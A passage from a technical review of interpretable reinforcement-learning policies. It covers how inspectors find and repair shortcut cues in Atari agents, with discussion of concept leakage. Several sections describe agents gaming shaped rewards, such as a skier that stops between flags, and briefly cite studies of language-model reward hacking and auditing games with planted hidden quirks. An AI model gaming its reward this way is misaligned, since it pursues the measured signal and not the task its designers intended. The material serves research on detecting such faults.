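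However, no ranking of cues holds for all agents. Langosco and colleagues' agents seemed to prefer colour, while Brown and Young's relied more on shape, especially crosses. Black was the weakest feature in Brown and Young's mazes, where the walls were also black. An inspector should therefore consider how each cue appears in the agent's input and what the agent learned before, and shouldn't rule out a proxy just because another agent ignored it.

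### The missing blind test

No published study seems to have measured how well readers can find a planted shortcut in a readable policy without being told what it is. Marton's DistShift case study didn't test whether independent readers could find the faulty trees.

Research on language models comes closer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and measure how much a tool helps an investigator find it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) adapts CoinRun's design by training a language model on questions whose correct answer is always option A, so the model learns to choose by position.

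In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five of the paper's authors independently labelled 120 shuffled responses without seeing their order in training. They had a definition of the shortcut, which made their task easier than discovering a shortcut that no one had described.

A similar test for readable policies would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could train many small decision trees on a game like CoinRun, some with the coin always at the end of the level and others with it placed at random. Readers would receive the trees without knowing which cue the researchers had planted or how many trees were faulty.

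The researchers would have to label the trees by their behaviour, because a planted cue doesn't always produce the expected rule. They could measure this with the *shortcut rate* from *When Listening Becomes Easier*, which is the percentage of test episodes in which a policy attempts the task suggested by the proxy cue instead of the one it was given. This distinguishes following the proxy from failing for other reasons.

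Good results with planted shortcuts might not carry over to faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* raises this concern about auditing games, and it seems at least as serious for decision trees. Experimenters can make sure that the concept vocabulary includes a cue they planted, but not one they haven't thought of.

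## Removing a shortcut by pruning concepts, editing rules or changing rewards

Once a reader has identified a faulty cue, the designers can try to remove it. If a Pong agent steers by its opponent's paddle, they can take that paddle out of the concept vocabulary or add a reward for staying level with the ball, then train a new agent. They can also rewrite the faulty line of the existing agent's policy. Researchers have tried all three on Atari agents, and scores mostly held up or improved, but showing that the fault has gone is harder.

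### Pruning the concept vocabulary

SCoBots, the agents whose tree exposed the Pong shortcut, turn objects into relations and relations into an action. Delfosse and colleagues allow designers to prune at four points:

| What the designers prune | Example in Pong |
|---|---|
| Properties of objects, or whole objects | colours, or the opponent's paddle |
| Relational functions | the function that names an object's colour |
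| The objects a function applies to | no vertical distance between the two paddles |
| Actions | "up" and "down" combined with the fire button, which duplicate plain "up" and "down" |

After pruning the list of concepts, the designers train a new network on the shorter list and distil it into a new tree, leaving the original trained policy unchanged.

Some of these options are weaker than they look. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that blocking the function that measures the distance between the two paddles would force the agent to rely on the ball. But if the agent still receives the height of each paddle, a neural network can compute the distance by subtracting one from the other. For the actual repair, the researchers removed the opponent from the object list, which also removes everything computed from its position.

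The retrained agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, and the unguided ones 17.2. These scores are indistinguishable, given three training runs each and a spread of almost 2 points. The retrained agents could also play NoEnemy, where the opponent is invisible. For LazyEnemy, where the opponent stands still after its shot, Delfosse and colleagues provide only a chart without printed scores, and they describe the misalignment as corrected in its caption. This is plausible, because the agent no longer receives the opponent's position.

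The scores don't show the effect of removing the opponent alone, because the researchers also pruned two properties, five relational functions and two actions from the Pong agents.

### Adding rewards built from concepts

Named concepts also make it easy to write an extra reward. Delfosse and colleagues define it as a weighted sum:

R_exp(Γ_t) = Σ α_g · g, summed over all g in Γ_t.

Γ_t is the list of relations at step t, g is the value of one of them, and α_g is a weight the designers choose. A positive weight rewards large values, and a negative weight penalizes them. Training adds the result to the game's own reward. For example, a weight of −0.01 on the vertical distance to the ball would reduce a Pong agent's reward by 0.2 per step when its paddle is 20 pixels above or below the ball.

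#### The skier that stopped

In Skiing, such a reward goes wrong because it is delayed, not because of a shortcut. The player skis down a slope and should pass through gates marked by pairs of flags. The game subtracts 3 to 7 points per step for elapsed time but rewards the gates only at the end of the run. The agents' training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for only about 0.7% of its value (0.99^500). Unguided SCoBots and deep agents both averaged −23,004, worse than the −17,098 from random play.

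Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to each of the next two flags. The formula in their appendix has no minus sign, but the text describes a reward for getting between the flags, so the intended version is presumably

R₁ = −(|x − x_left| + |x − x_right|).

The agent learned to ski to a position between the flags and stop there.

An invented example shows why the skier gets more reward by stopping. Suppose the flags are at 60 and 92. Anywhere between them, the skier's distances to the two flags add up to 32, the smallest possible sum. The next gate is further left, with flags at 20 and 52. If the skier passes through the first gate at 76, its distances to the new flags are 56 and 24, which add up to 80. The added reward therefore drops from −32 to −80 per step and returns to −32 only once the skier is between the new flags, whereas stopping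 before the first gate keeps it at −32.

The researchers then added the skier's downhill speed as a second term. With this term and some pruning, the guided SCoBots averaged −6,530, about 83% of the way from random play to the human score of −4,336, although the spread was large (3,326). Delfosse and colleagues call this human-level, which slightly overstates the result.

Rewarding progress instead of position would have been safer. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, where Φ is any function of the state, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ measures closeness to the gate, an agent earns almost nothing by standing still, as with the progress bonus in Kangaroo. The Skiing formula in the paper's main text uses the change in distance since the previous step, while the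 appendix uses the distance itself. It isn't clear which version was used to train the final agents.

#### Staying level with the ball

To speed up early learning in Pong, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. Without it, a random agent needs about 2,230 steps on average to see its first reward. With the extra reward, a beginner makes a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers observed that agents trained this way don't rely on the opponent, but they give no scores to support this.

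The effect makes sense because the added reward applies at every step, so an agent that copies the opponent's height loses reward when the ball is travelling away and the opponent's paddle is lagging behind it. Under the game's own reward, an agent does almost as well by following the opponent's paddle as by following the ball. Unlike pruning, this repair lets the agent keep using the opponent's position to aim.

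The added reward's weight has to be small, however. The reward is highest when the ball is level with the middle of the paddle, and the opponent easily returns shots from there. With too large a weight, an agent could earn more from long rallies than from winning points.

### Editing the program

Designers can also repair a policy without retraining if it is short enough to edit by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which distils a network into a decision tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves, then converts the tree into a Python program that designers can edit. Each test in the tree can use one quantity or the difference between two, so designers don't have to supply distances as separate concepts. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they were distilled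 from in six of eight Atari games.

Their Pong program scores 15.5 and has six conditional tests, one of which uses the opponent's paddle. This is the relevant part, which applies unless the agent's own paddle is far above the ball:

```
ball in the opponent's half ?
├── yes: opponent's paddle above a fixed height ?
│        ├── yes: DOWN
│        └── no:  UP
└── no:  (tests of the ball and own paddle only)
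```

Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that test. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped in LazyEnemy.

The original program moves the agent's paddle down when the opponent's is high and up when it is low, rather than keeping the two level as their description suggests. The edit removed the dependence on the opponent, but the paddle now moves down when the ball is high and up when the ball is low, which makes no obvious sense as a strategy for catching it. The edited program presumably still works because the ball is far away when this rule applies, and the rules for the agent's own half do the catching.

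Swapping one name for another is riskier in a larger tree. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a Pong tree that it attributes to SCoBots. Five of the tree's 31 tests involve the opponent's paddle. One compares the heights of the two paddles, and replacing the opponent with the ball would make it compare the player's paddle with the ball, as a designer would want. Another subtracts the opponent's previous height from the ball's current height. The same swap would make it measure the ball's vertical speed, but with a cutoff chosen for the height difference between the ball and the opponent.

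Kohler and colleagues also edited a program for Seaquest, in which a submarine should pick up divers and bring them to the surface. The game rewards shooting enemies but gives nothing for each diver brought back, and the original program rarely surfaced with them. The researchers added a two-line rule at the top that sends the submarine up whenever the first diver in the object list has a positive horizontal coordinate. Without any training, this edit raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. This measure is lenient, since the manual asks players to retrieve as many divers as they can.

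### Accepting an edit only if nothing else gets worse

A hand edit can break behaviour that nobody thought to test. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, propose a formal check. Their policy is a collection of readable rules and facts that an ordinary program executes. Between test runs, a language model studies the failures and proposes a small edit. A separate program checks that the edit is well formed, then tests the edited policy K′ against the current policy K. It accepts the edit only if

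- M_protect(K′) ≥ M_protect(K), and
- either M_focus(K′) > M_focus(K), or M_focus is unchanged and H_focus(K′) > H_focus(K).

M_focus is the success rate on tasks the edit should repair, and M_protect is the success rate on tasks it must not damage. H_focus is another measure declared in advance, such as a reduction in invalid actions.

In one example, a household agent holds an object in front of a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. The edit adds a rule to open the cabinet first. This edit is accepted only if the agent gets better at using closed containers and no worse at using open ones.

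Cao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The policy started without any task rules and solved none of the 134 tasks. Three rounds of editing added 13 rules, and the success rate rose to 100%:

| Round | Behaviour added | Tasks of this kind solved | Loss on tasks already solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picking up and placing objects | 0 → 41 of 41 | none |
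| 2 | using a light | 0 → 18 of 18 | none |
| 3 | cleaning, heating and cooling | 0 → 75 of 75 | none |

They also tested the system on web shopping, text-based crafting and simulated robot manipulation, but not on Atari games or planted shortcuts. The ALFWorld edits added missing behaviour, which is easy to notice because an agent that can't open a cabinet visibly fails. The Pong agent was already winning when its shortcut was discovered, so its results in ordinary games would not have prompted this kind of edit.

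Cao and colleagues state explicitly that the acceptance rule guarantees only that the measured success rate on the chosen protected tasks doesn't fall. It is unclear how much this check contributed. They publish a complete count for one ALFWorld run, in which the check accepted all ten proposals, but in the robot tasks it rejected some edits that improved intermediate movements without completing the task.

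The rule would need some changes for Atari. A designer could use LazyEnemy as the focus and ordinary Pong as the protected task, but Pong scores vary by chance. An edit that made no real difference to ordinary play would fail a strict comparison about half the time, so the rule would need some tolerance. In Kangaroo, protecting the score could block a correct repair if reaching the joey meant giving up points for punching monkeys. The rule would have to protect the behaviour that the designers want instead of the score.

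### Readable rules that choose among neural skills

Emunds and colleagues make only the top level of the policy readable. In their system, NEXUS, a short set of rules chooses a skill at every step, and a neural network for that skill chooses the action. Each skill has its own reward, written in terms of objects. These are the rules for Seaquest:

```
oxygen low, or all divers collected ?
├── yes: SURFACE
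└── no:  enemy close ?
         ├── yes: FIGHT
         └── no:  diver available ?
                  ├── yes: RESCUE
                  └── no:  FIGHT
```

In a more flexible version, the rules only determine which skills are allowed, and a network chooses among those. A third version has no rules, and a network alone chooses the skill.

Emunds and colleagues trained these agents on Seaquest and Kangaroo and tested them on the ordinary games and versions without threats. They used PPO and PQN, a relative of DQN, as baselines and gave all agents object lists instead of pixels. Progress in Kangaroo is how far up the level the agent gets.

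| Agent | Seaquest score: ordinary → no threats | Divers collected: ordinary → no threats | Kangaroo progress: ordinary → no threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 → 0 | 6.7 → 4.7 | 33% → 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 → 0 | 4.8 → 4.0 | 47% → 41% |
| NEXUS, no rules | 2,101 → 0 | 9.2 → 6.7 | 71% → 59% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 2,229 → 9,417 | 12.4 → 41.0 | 84% → 52% |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 2,186 → 2,483 | 10.8 → 15.3 | 86% → 72% |

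In Seaquest with no enemies to shoot, the baselines scored nothing, while the agent with fixed rules collected more than three times as many divers as before, because its rules send it straight to the divers when no enemy is close. In Kangaroo without threats, both agents with rules made more progress than the baselines but did worse than they had with threats. The agent with fixed rules fell from 84% to 52%.

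The extra rewards alone don't account for the improvement. In a control experiment, Emunds and colleagues trained a single PQN network on the same skill rewards, and in one version the NEXUS rules selected which reward applied at each step. The network learned some of the skills but coordinated them poorly, and it performed far worse than NEXUS overall.

The comparison with SCoBots is less informative. Emunds and colleagues list SCoBots at 1,055 in ordinary Seaquest and 2,777 in ordinary Kangaroo, with 0 on both simplified games. The scores on the ordinary games come from unguided SCoBots. Guided SCoBots did better in both games, scoring 2,411 in Seaquest, so the table doesn't show whether NEXUS is better than a SCoBot that someone has already repaired. BlendRL, an older system that combines hand-written logic with a network, made more progress in Kangaroo than any version of NEXUS, both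 with and without threats.

NEXUS depends on designers knowing the intended goal beforehand. The language model GPT-4o drafted the Atari skills, rewards and rules from the games' manuals, and the researchers then revised them. The draft for Kangaroo gave a reward of 0.1 for each upward step. The final version rewards vertical movement, penalizes the agent for staying too low, and gives nothing when it crashes. Such rewards are a reasonable way to prevent a known problem, such as the agent fighting monkeys on the bottom floor, but they don't alert designers to cues they haven't thought of.

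Shortcuts can also remain inside the skills. If a Pong skill for reaching the ball receives the opponent's position, its network can learn to follow the opponent while the readable rule above it still looks sensible. Emunds and colleagues trained NEXUS on Pong, but their tests on simplified games cover only Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

### Problems that a repair can leave behind

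A proxy cue may also have a legitimate use. In Pong, the opponent's position is a poor way to find the ball, but it can help the agent decide where to aim. Removing it did not measurably reduce performance against the built-in opponent because, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, the agent can win with steep shots that are hard to catch. Against an opponent that could reach those shots, an agent without this information would be at a disadvantage because it could not learn to adjust its aim to the opponent's position.

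Designers can prune a concept that seems unnecessary but that the agent needs, which may have happened in Boxing. The guided SCoBots scored 69.0 there, compared with 97.1 for the unguided ones. Delfosse and colleagues had pruned several concepts, including velocity and the boxers' previous positions, which probably made it harder to anticipate the opponent's movements. In Seaquest, by contrast, guided agents scored more than twice as much as unguided ones, and training took about 9 hours instead of 25.

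Removing one shortcut may also make an agent rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses this problem, known as Whac-a-Mole, in classifiers. Any set of corrections covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. Pong has few other possible shortcuts once the opponent is removed, but larger games have more. If a Kangaroo agent relied on the floor number instead of the ladder, pruning that number would achieve little, because the kangaroo's own height identifies the floor just as well.

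The variant that exposed the original fault may not expose a new one. An agent that isn't given the opponent's position will pass NoEnemy even if it relies on another proxy, as long as that proxy still works there. Designers therefore need to read any retrained policy, even if its vocabulary looks safe, and build a test for each suspicious cue they find. A hand edit, by contrast, leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so a reader can concentrate on the changed line and the situations in which it applies.

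None of these repairs fixes an already trained neural network. When Kohler and colleagues edited their Pong program, the network it imitated stayed the same. Retraining a SCoBot likewise doesn't change the deep agents that also failed, and those agents have no list of named concepts to prune. Designers can use the repaired readable policy instead if it plays well enough. If they still want a deep agent, they have to train the existing one further or train a new one, perhaps using games in which the opponent sometimes stands still, and then test the resulting network itself.

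## What the choice of concepts hides

Someone reading a policy can find only the cues that its concepts can express, which limits the faults that designers can repair. Researchers found the Pong shortcut because the object list included the opponent's paddle. Nobody could have found it in Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree, whose inputs left that paddle out.

What a missing cue means depends on whether the tree belongs to an agent built on the concept vocabulary or imitates a network that reads pixels.

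### When the agent never receives the cue

An agent built on a set of concepts can't use a cue from outside that set unless it reconstructs the cue from those concepts. This restriction is useful to anyone who plans to deploy that agent, but it isn't evidence about which cues a deep agent trained on the same game uses.

Suppose, for example, that a deep agent recognizes the ball in Breakout by its brightness and fails when the ball changes colour. A decision-tree agent without colour concepts could not have this fault. Someone who read the tree to learn about the deep agent would find no test of colour and might wrongly conclude that the deep agent doesn't rely on it.

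The guided SCoBots are agents of this kind. Delfosse and colleagues pruned every colour concept from them in all nine games, so their trees could not reveal a dependence on colour.

### When a tree imitates a network that sees more

A tree distilled from a pixel-based network can mislead more seriously. If the network uses a cue that is not on the list of concepts, the tree will test whichever listed concept best predicts the network's actions, and a reader will mistake that concept for the cause.

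Here is an invented example. In a game like Pong, a lamp at the edge of the screen is usually on when the ball is higher than the agent's paddle and off when it is lower. The network ignores the ball, moving up when the lamp is on and down when it is off. The vocabulary contains "ball higher than paddle" but no lamp. These are the counts for 1,000 recorded states:

| | Ball higher | Ball lower |
|---|---|---|
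| Lamp on, network moves up | 475 | 25 |
| Lamp off, network moves down | 25 | 475 |

The best available tree moves up when the ball is higher and down otherwise. It agrees with the network in 95% of the 1,000 states. A reader would probably conclude that the network follows the ball and makes a few mistakes, although the ball has no influence on it. If the lamp switched on and off at random, the agreement would drop to about 50%.

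For any set of concepts, the highest agreement that a tree can reach is

F_max = Σ P(c) · max_a P(a | c), summed over all combinations of concept values c.

P(c) is the share of states with those values, and P(a | c) is how often the network chooses action a in them. In the example, F_max = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95. A larger tree can't exceed F_max on new states, so if a shortfall persists as the tree grows, the vocabulary may be missing something. But a network that sometimes acts at random would produce the same shortfall.

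High agreement is even less informative. If the lamp had never been wrong in the recorded states, F_max would be 100% and the tree would still test the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization arises in the same situation.

A missing concept can also make a sound agent look faulty. Suppose a Pong network follows the ball, but the vocabulary includes only the two paddles. Since the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, the distilled tree would compare the paddles, and a reader would report a shortcut that the network doesn't have.

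An experimenter can catch these mistakes without knowing what the hidden cue is. In the lamp example, they only need to edit recorded screens to move the ball from above the paddle to below it, changing nothing else. The network would still move the paddle up, which would show that the tree's explanation is wrong, but not what the right one is.

SCoBots' own trees largely avoid this problem, because the small network that each tree imitates received the same concepts as the tree.

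### What SCoBots can express

The full SCoBots vocabulary is short:

| Kind | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Properties of one object | category, current and previous position, orientation where available, colour values |
| Relations for one object | speed, velocity, colour name |
| Relations between two objects | horizontal and vertical distance, straight-line distance, midpoint, projection of one object onto the other's path |

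Designers can also limit the agent to the nearest few objects.

Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge one major gap in their concepts, which do not describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Suppose two ghosts are both 20 pixels from the player in a straight line, but one is in the same corridor and the other is behind a wall, 100 pixels away by the shortest route. The concepts assign both ghosts the same distance. A network that takes pixels as input can detect the wall, but a tree distilled from it with these concepts could represent the wall only through a set of cutoffs on screen coordinates, which would be hard to recognize as a maze. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding representations that support route-finding, and mention that platform games have a similar need.

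The list of concepts has other gaps. It includes only one earlier position for each object, so no concept records how long something has been going on. A tree therefore could not contain a rule such as "wait 30 steps, then move."

Some gaps come from the software that supplies the objects. *Frog Soup* (2025) tested language models on Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. It gave the models object lists from OCAtari, the tool that SCoBots use. The lists left out the boundary between road and river, the five home bases the frog must reach, the remaining lives, the time bar and the score. A deep agent sees all of these on the screen and could use any of them as a proxy cue.

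Even a listed concept may not mean exactly what its name suggests. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) explains that SCoBots reserve a fixed number of places for each category of object. The software fills these places in order of distance from a key object, usually the player, and enters zeros for missing objects. "Monkey 2" can therefore refer to different monkeys at different moments, and a number computed from a missing object looks like any other number. The hidden opponent in NoEnemy was presumably one of these missing objects.

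Longer lists of concepts have drawbacks too. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, each with several relations, while the three moving objects in Pong form only three pairs. Training an unguided SCoBot on Kangaroo took over 21 hours, compared with 6 hours for a guided one. Delfosse and colleagues also point out that irrelevant concepts make the tree harder to inspect, so they pruned heavily. Their guided agents received only the two nearest objects in Kangaroo and the four nearest in Freeway. But each cut also removes cues that a deep agent might be using.

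### Missing relations and noisy positions

Trees depend on relations between objects more than networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed these relations and kept only the properties of single objects, trees performed worse in most games, while networks performed noticeably worse only in Seaquest.

Without a concept for the distance to the ball, a Pong tree could divide the vertical position of the agent's paddle into ten bands of about 16 pixels and compare the ball with a different cutoff in each band. The tree would need nine tests to find the band and ten for the ball, instead of one test in total, and its cutoffs would still be off by up to 8 pixels. A reader would have trouble seeing that these 19 tests amount to "follow the ball", and a shortcut based on the opponent's paddle would be just as hard to spot. Leaving out a relation can therefore hide a cue even when the vocabulary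 contains everything needed to compute it.

The Seaquest result is puzzling, though. According to the paper's list of pruned concepts, the guided agents started with no relations, yet they outscored the unguided ones. Either the test used a different starting vocabulary or the list contains a mistake.

In every game except Kangaroo, agents also coped with a simulated detector that missed 5% of objects and made position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Delfosse and colleagues based these figures on an earlier detector's performance.

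This is encouraging, but all of these agents used neural action selectors. Trees may cope less well, because a relation between two objects combines the errors in both. If the errors are independent, the error in the distance between two objects has a standard deviation of 3√2 ≈ 4.2 pixels, and both objects are visible only 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. One SCoBot tree for Skiing tests whether the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. If the true distance is 12, this noise would make the agent take the wrong branch about a quarter of the time. Delfosse and colleagues suggest filters that smooth positions over time, which would probably help trees as well.

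### Learned object detectors

Outside an emulator, nobody can read object positions from a game's memory. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting built the first SCoBot that learns to detect objects without labelled examples. A network learns to reconstruct screen images as a background plus separate objects, using motion information to focus on the things that move. A clustering method then sorts the objects into categories, and a tracker links them from one frame to the next. The relations and the reinforcement learning work as before. Finally, the researchers used ECLAIRE to convert the trained network into if-then rules that vote on the action.

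They tried four configurations in each game, varying the size of the network and how many concepts they pruned. These are the best average scores for each combination:

| Policy | Input | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | exact objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Network | learned detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | exact objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules | learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |

Detection errors greatly reduced scores in Boxing. They seem to have had little effect in Pong, but the score of 14.4 is the best of four very uneven results, each averaged over only five episodes. The other three rule sets that used the learned detector in Pong scored between −7.6 and −3.2.

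In Skiing, the detector labelled many of the trees on the slope as the player. Grandien and colleagues didn't train a policy for this game, but if they had, the mistake would have seriously misled anyone reading it. A rule about the distance from the player to the flag might have used the distance from a tree to the flag instead.

The learned detector did not add to the set of concepts either, since it supplied only locations and categories, without the orientation that matters in Skiing. The researchers filtered out scores and timers and trained the detector on screens from random play, so it would never have seen objects that appear only later in a game. They also concede that the rules are hard to interpret. There are many rules, their conditions are long, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply in the same state.

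*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) avoids feeding a policy extracted objects, partly because training an extractor first takes extra computation. Instead, it hides every pixel that doesn't belong to an object and gives the masked image to an ordinary network. This removes background cues, but it produces no named concepts, so its policy can't be read.

### Leakage in learned concepts

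SCoBots compute their relations with fixed formulas, so a distance contains no additional information. When a network learns the value of a concept from images, that value may carry information beyond what the concept's name describes, which is called *leakage*.

Suppose a network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for "the ball is higher", and anything above 0.5 counts as yes. When the ball is higher, the network could output 0.98 if the opponent's paddle is also high and 0.90 if that paddle is low. The yes-or-no answer would always be correct. But a decision tree that tests whether the number exceeds 0.94 would be responding to the position of the opponent's paddle, though a reader would see a rule about the ball.

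*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from image classification in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because this helps the model predict the label "male". Such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly lower the model's performance.

Leakage often results from the training objective. Researchers commonly train the concepts and the task together by minimizing

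L = L_task + λ · L_concept,

where λ sets the importance of predicting the concepts correctly. If λ is small, the network can improve its task performance by packing useful extras into the concept values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that leakage falls as λ rises, but that above about 10 the model may learn the task poorly.

#### Measuring it

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

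I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the label to predict, c the true concepts and ĉ the learned ones. H is the remaining uncertainty, which can be measured in bits. To estimate the two terms, they train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true and learned concepts together. On synthetic data, the estimates generally fell as they built in less leakage, although a few were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information.

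In the lamp example, the network's action serves as the label. Knowing whether the ball is higher leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the action. If the learned concept "ball higher" also encodes the lamp, that uncertainty disappears, so the leakage is 0.29 bits out of a possible 1. The lamp determines every action despite this low score, so low leakage doesn't show that the hidden cue is unimportant.

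*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure of leakage, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. That maximum is 95% in the lamp example, so a model that predicted the network's actions perfectly would have to be leaking. But a model that scores below the maximum could still be leaking.

#### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

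Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard design is at fault because training requires each component z_j of the model to predict its concept c_j but doesn't require it to encode only that concept. One component could even encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

They propose adding a penalty that pushes I(Z_j; X | C_j) towards zero, where X is the input, so that the component carries no information about the image beyond the concept itself. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the component towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, and adding random noise during training. In the earlier illustration, 0.90 and 0.98 would have to move towards the same value, which leaves little room to encode the opponent's paddle. A cruder remedy is to round each concept to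 yes or no before using it. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rounding reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

#### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage must lose accuracy. In one experiment, models had to identify bird species with only 22 concepts available. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unnamed values. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

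On this view, leakage is *benign* if the extra values supply the information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalizes errors made when all the concepts have their true values.

The argument is persuasive for someone who wants accurate predictions with a partial explanation, but much weaker for someone checking for shortcuts. The missing information that must be supplied includes every cue that helps predict the label in the training data, even cues the designers would reject. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcut learning is a legitimate concern but regards it as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to disprove it.

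For each species, the leaky model shared on average 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted concepts with the model without leakage. But its accuracy was 26 percentage points higher, so the unnamed values probably mattered a great deal in combination, and a reader who looked only at the top five concepts would miss them.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the two conditions don't guarantee that correcting a concept improves the prediction. They trained models on bird images with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders. With the proposed training term, correcting all the concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the sampled orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Another term,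 which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4%. The average harm was small even at its worst point, but it grew as the concept sets became less complete.

None of these leakage results come from games. Almudévar and colleagues work on supervised learning, Makonnen and colleagues used synthetic data, and the other experiments used either image classification or synthetic data. The results don't apply to the Pong, Kangaroo and DistShift trees, whose concepts came from exact game data. They would matter for an agent that learned its concepts from pixels while learning to earn reward, since it would have the same incentive to leak. A detector trained separately, like the one Grandien and colleagues built, has less incentive because it isn't trained on the reward.

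### Concepts proposed by language models

Language models can produce more concepts than a designer would think of. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that process both images and text to obtain meaningful features from the screen. It trains a separate module to extract these features, then uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree on them. The tree's tests are smooth functions during training, but when the agent acts, each test compares one feature with a cutoff.

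This saves designers work, but the list may have gaps. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that image classifiers with automatically generated concepts tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists lack useful information. The method also requires concepts that someone can put into words and that the language model understands.

An inspector searching for shortcuts needs concepts for what a good player should watch and for the irrelevant things that happen to coincide with it. A model asked what matters in a game will probably list only the first kind. Designers could explicitly request the second, for example by asking for everything on the screen that moves with the ball. Even then, a network may use a pattern that fits no simple description. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept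 bottlenecks, points out that most such work assumes concepts are easy to perceive.

### Unnamed features

A tree can also take its inputs directly from a network. *ReShap* condenses each Atari screen into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, using the image-processing layers of a network. It then fits a tree that predicts the agent's action from these numbers. In Ms. Pac-Man, one decision by a PPO agent follows this path:

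```
F13 = 6.81     greater than 0.81 ?        yes
F7  = 0.00     at most 1.97 ?             yes
F11 = 11.71    at most 20.08 ?            yes  →  action 7
```

If the agent acts only through these 16 numbers, every cue it uses must affect them, so the coverage is excellent. In this game, the full tree earned almost exactly the same return as the agent. But a reader can't tell from the path whether the agent is avoiding a ghost, following a wall or reacting to the score display. A language model asked to explain the decision in plain words could only restate which features were above or below their cutoffs. The paper lists this loss of meaning as a limitation.

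They also applied the method to LunarLander, a moon-landing game whose inputs already have names. On one path, the policy fires the main engine because the lander is falling faster than a cutoff and isn't turning too quickly in one direction. A reader can judge at once whether this makes sense.

Experimenters can test whether a concept matters without knowing what it means. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns each position to a numbered concept. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever concept C16 was active, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. C16 was active in 15.4% of positions, so some of the drop may be due to the number of random moves. The test shows that the agent needs good moves in those positions, but not what the positions have in common.

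Naming a feature after the listed concept that correlates with it most strongly would repeat the mistake from the lamp example, where the strongest correlation was with the ball.

The available options trade coverage against readability:

| Inputs to the policy | Cues they can carry | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact objects and fixed relations | only listed ones | clear names |
| Objects from a learned detector | only detected ones | names that may refer to the wrong object |
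| Learned concepts | listed ones and whatever leaks in | names that may be incomplete |
| Unnamed network features | nearly everything the network uses | numbers without meanings |

Designers could combine the two extremes by fitting one tree to a deep agent's actions using only named concepts and another using both the named concepts and the unnamed features. If the second tree predicts the agent's actions better in new states, the named concepts leave out something the agent uses. In the lamp example, agreement with the agent would rise from 95% to 100%. The trees would predict different actions in the 50 states where the lamp and the ball point to different actions, and someone looking through those screens might well notice the lamp. The comparison would fail if the two cues coincided in every recorded state, so the recordings should include game variants as well as ordinary play.

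## What saliency maps, probes and distilled trees show about the original network

A readable policy gives only indirect evidence about a deep agent, so researchers have also examined the networks themselves. They map which pixels influence a network, try to read information from its internal values, and edit those values to see what changes. None of these methods requires a concept vocabulary in advance. But when two cues coincide in ordinary play, telling them apart with these methods can be as hard as telling them apart from the score.

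### Importance maps in Pong

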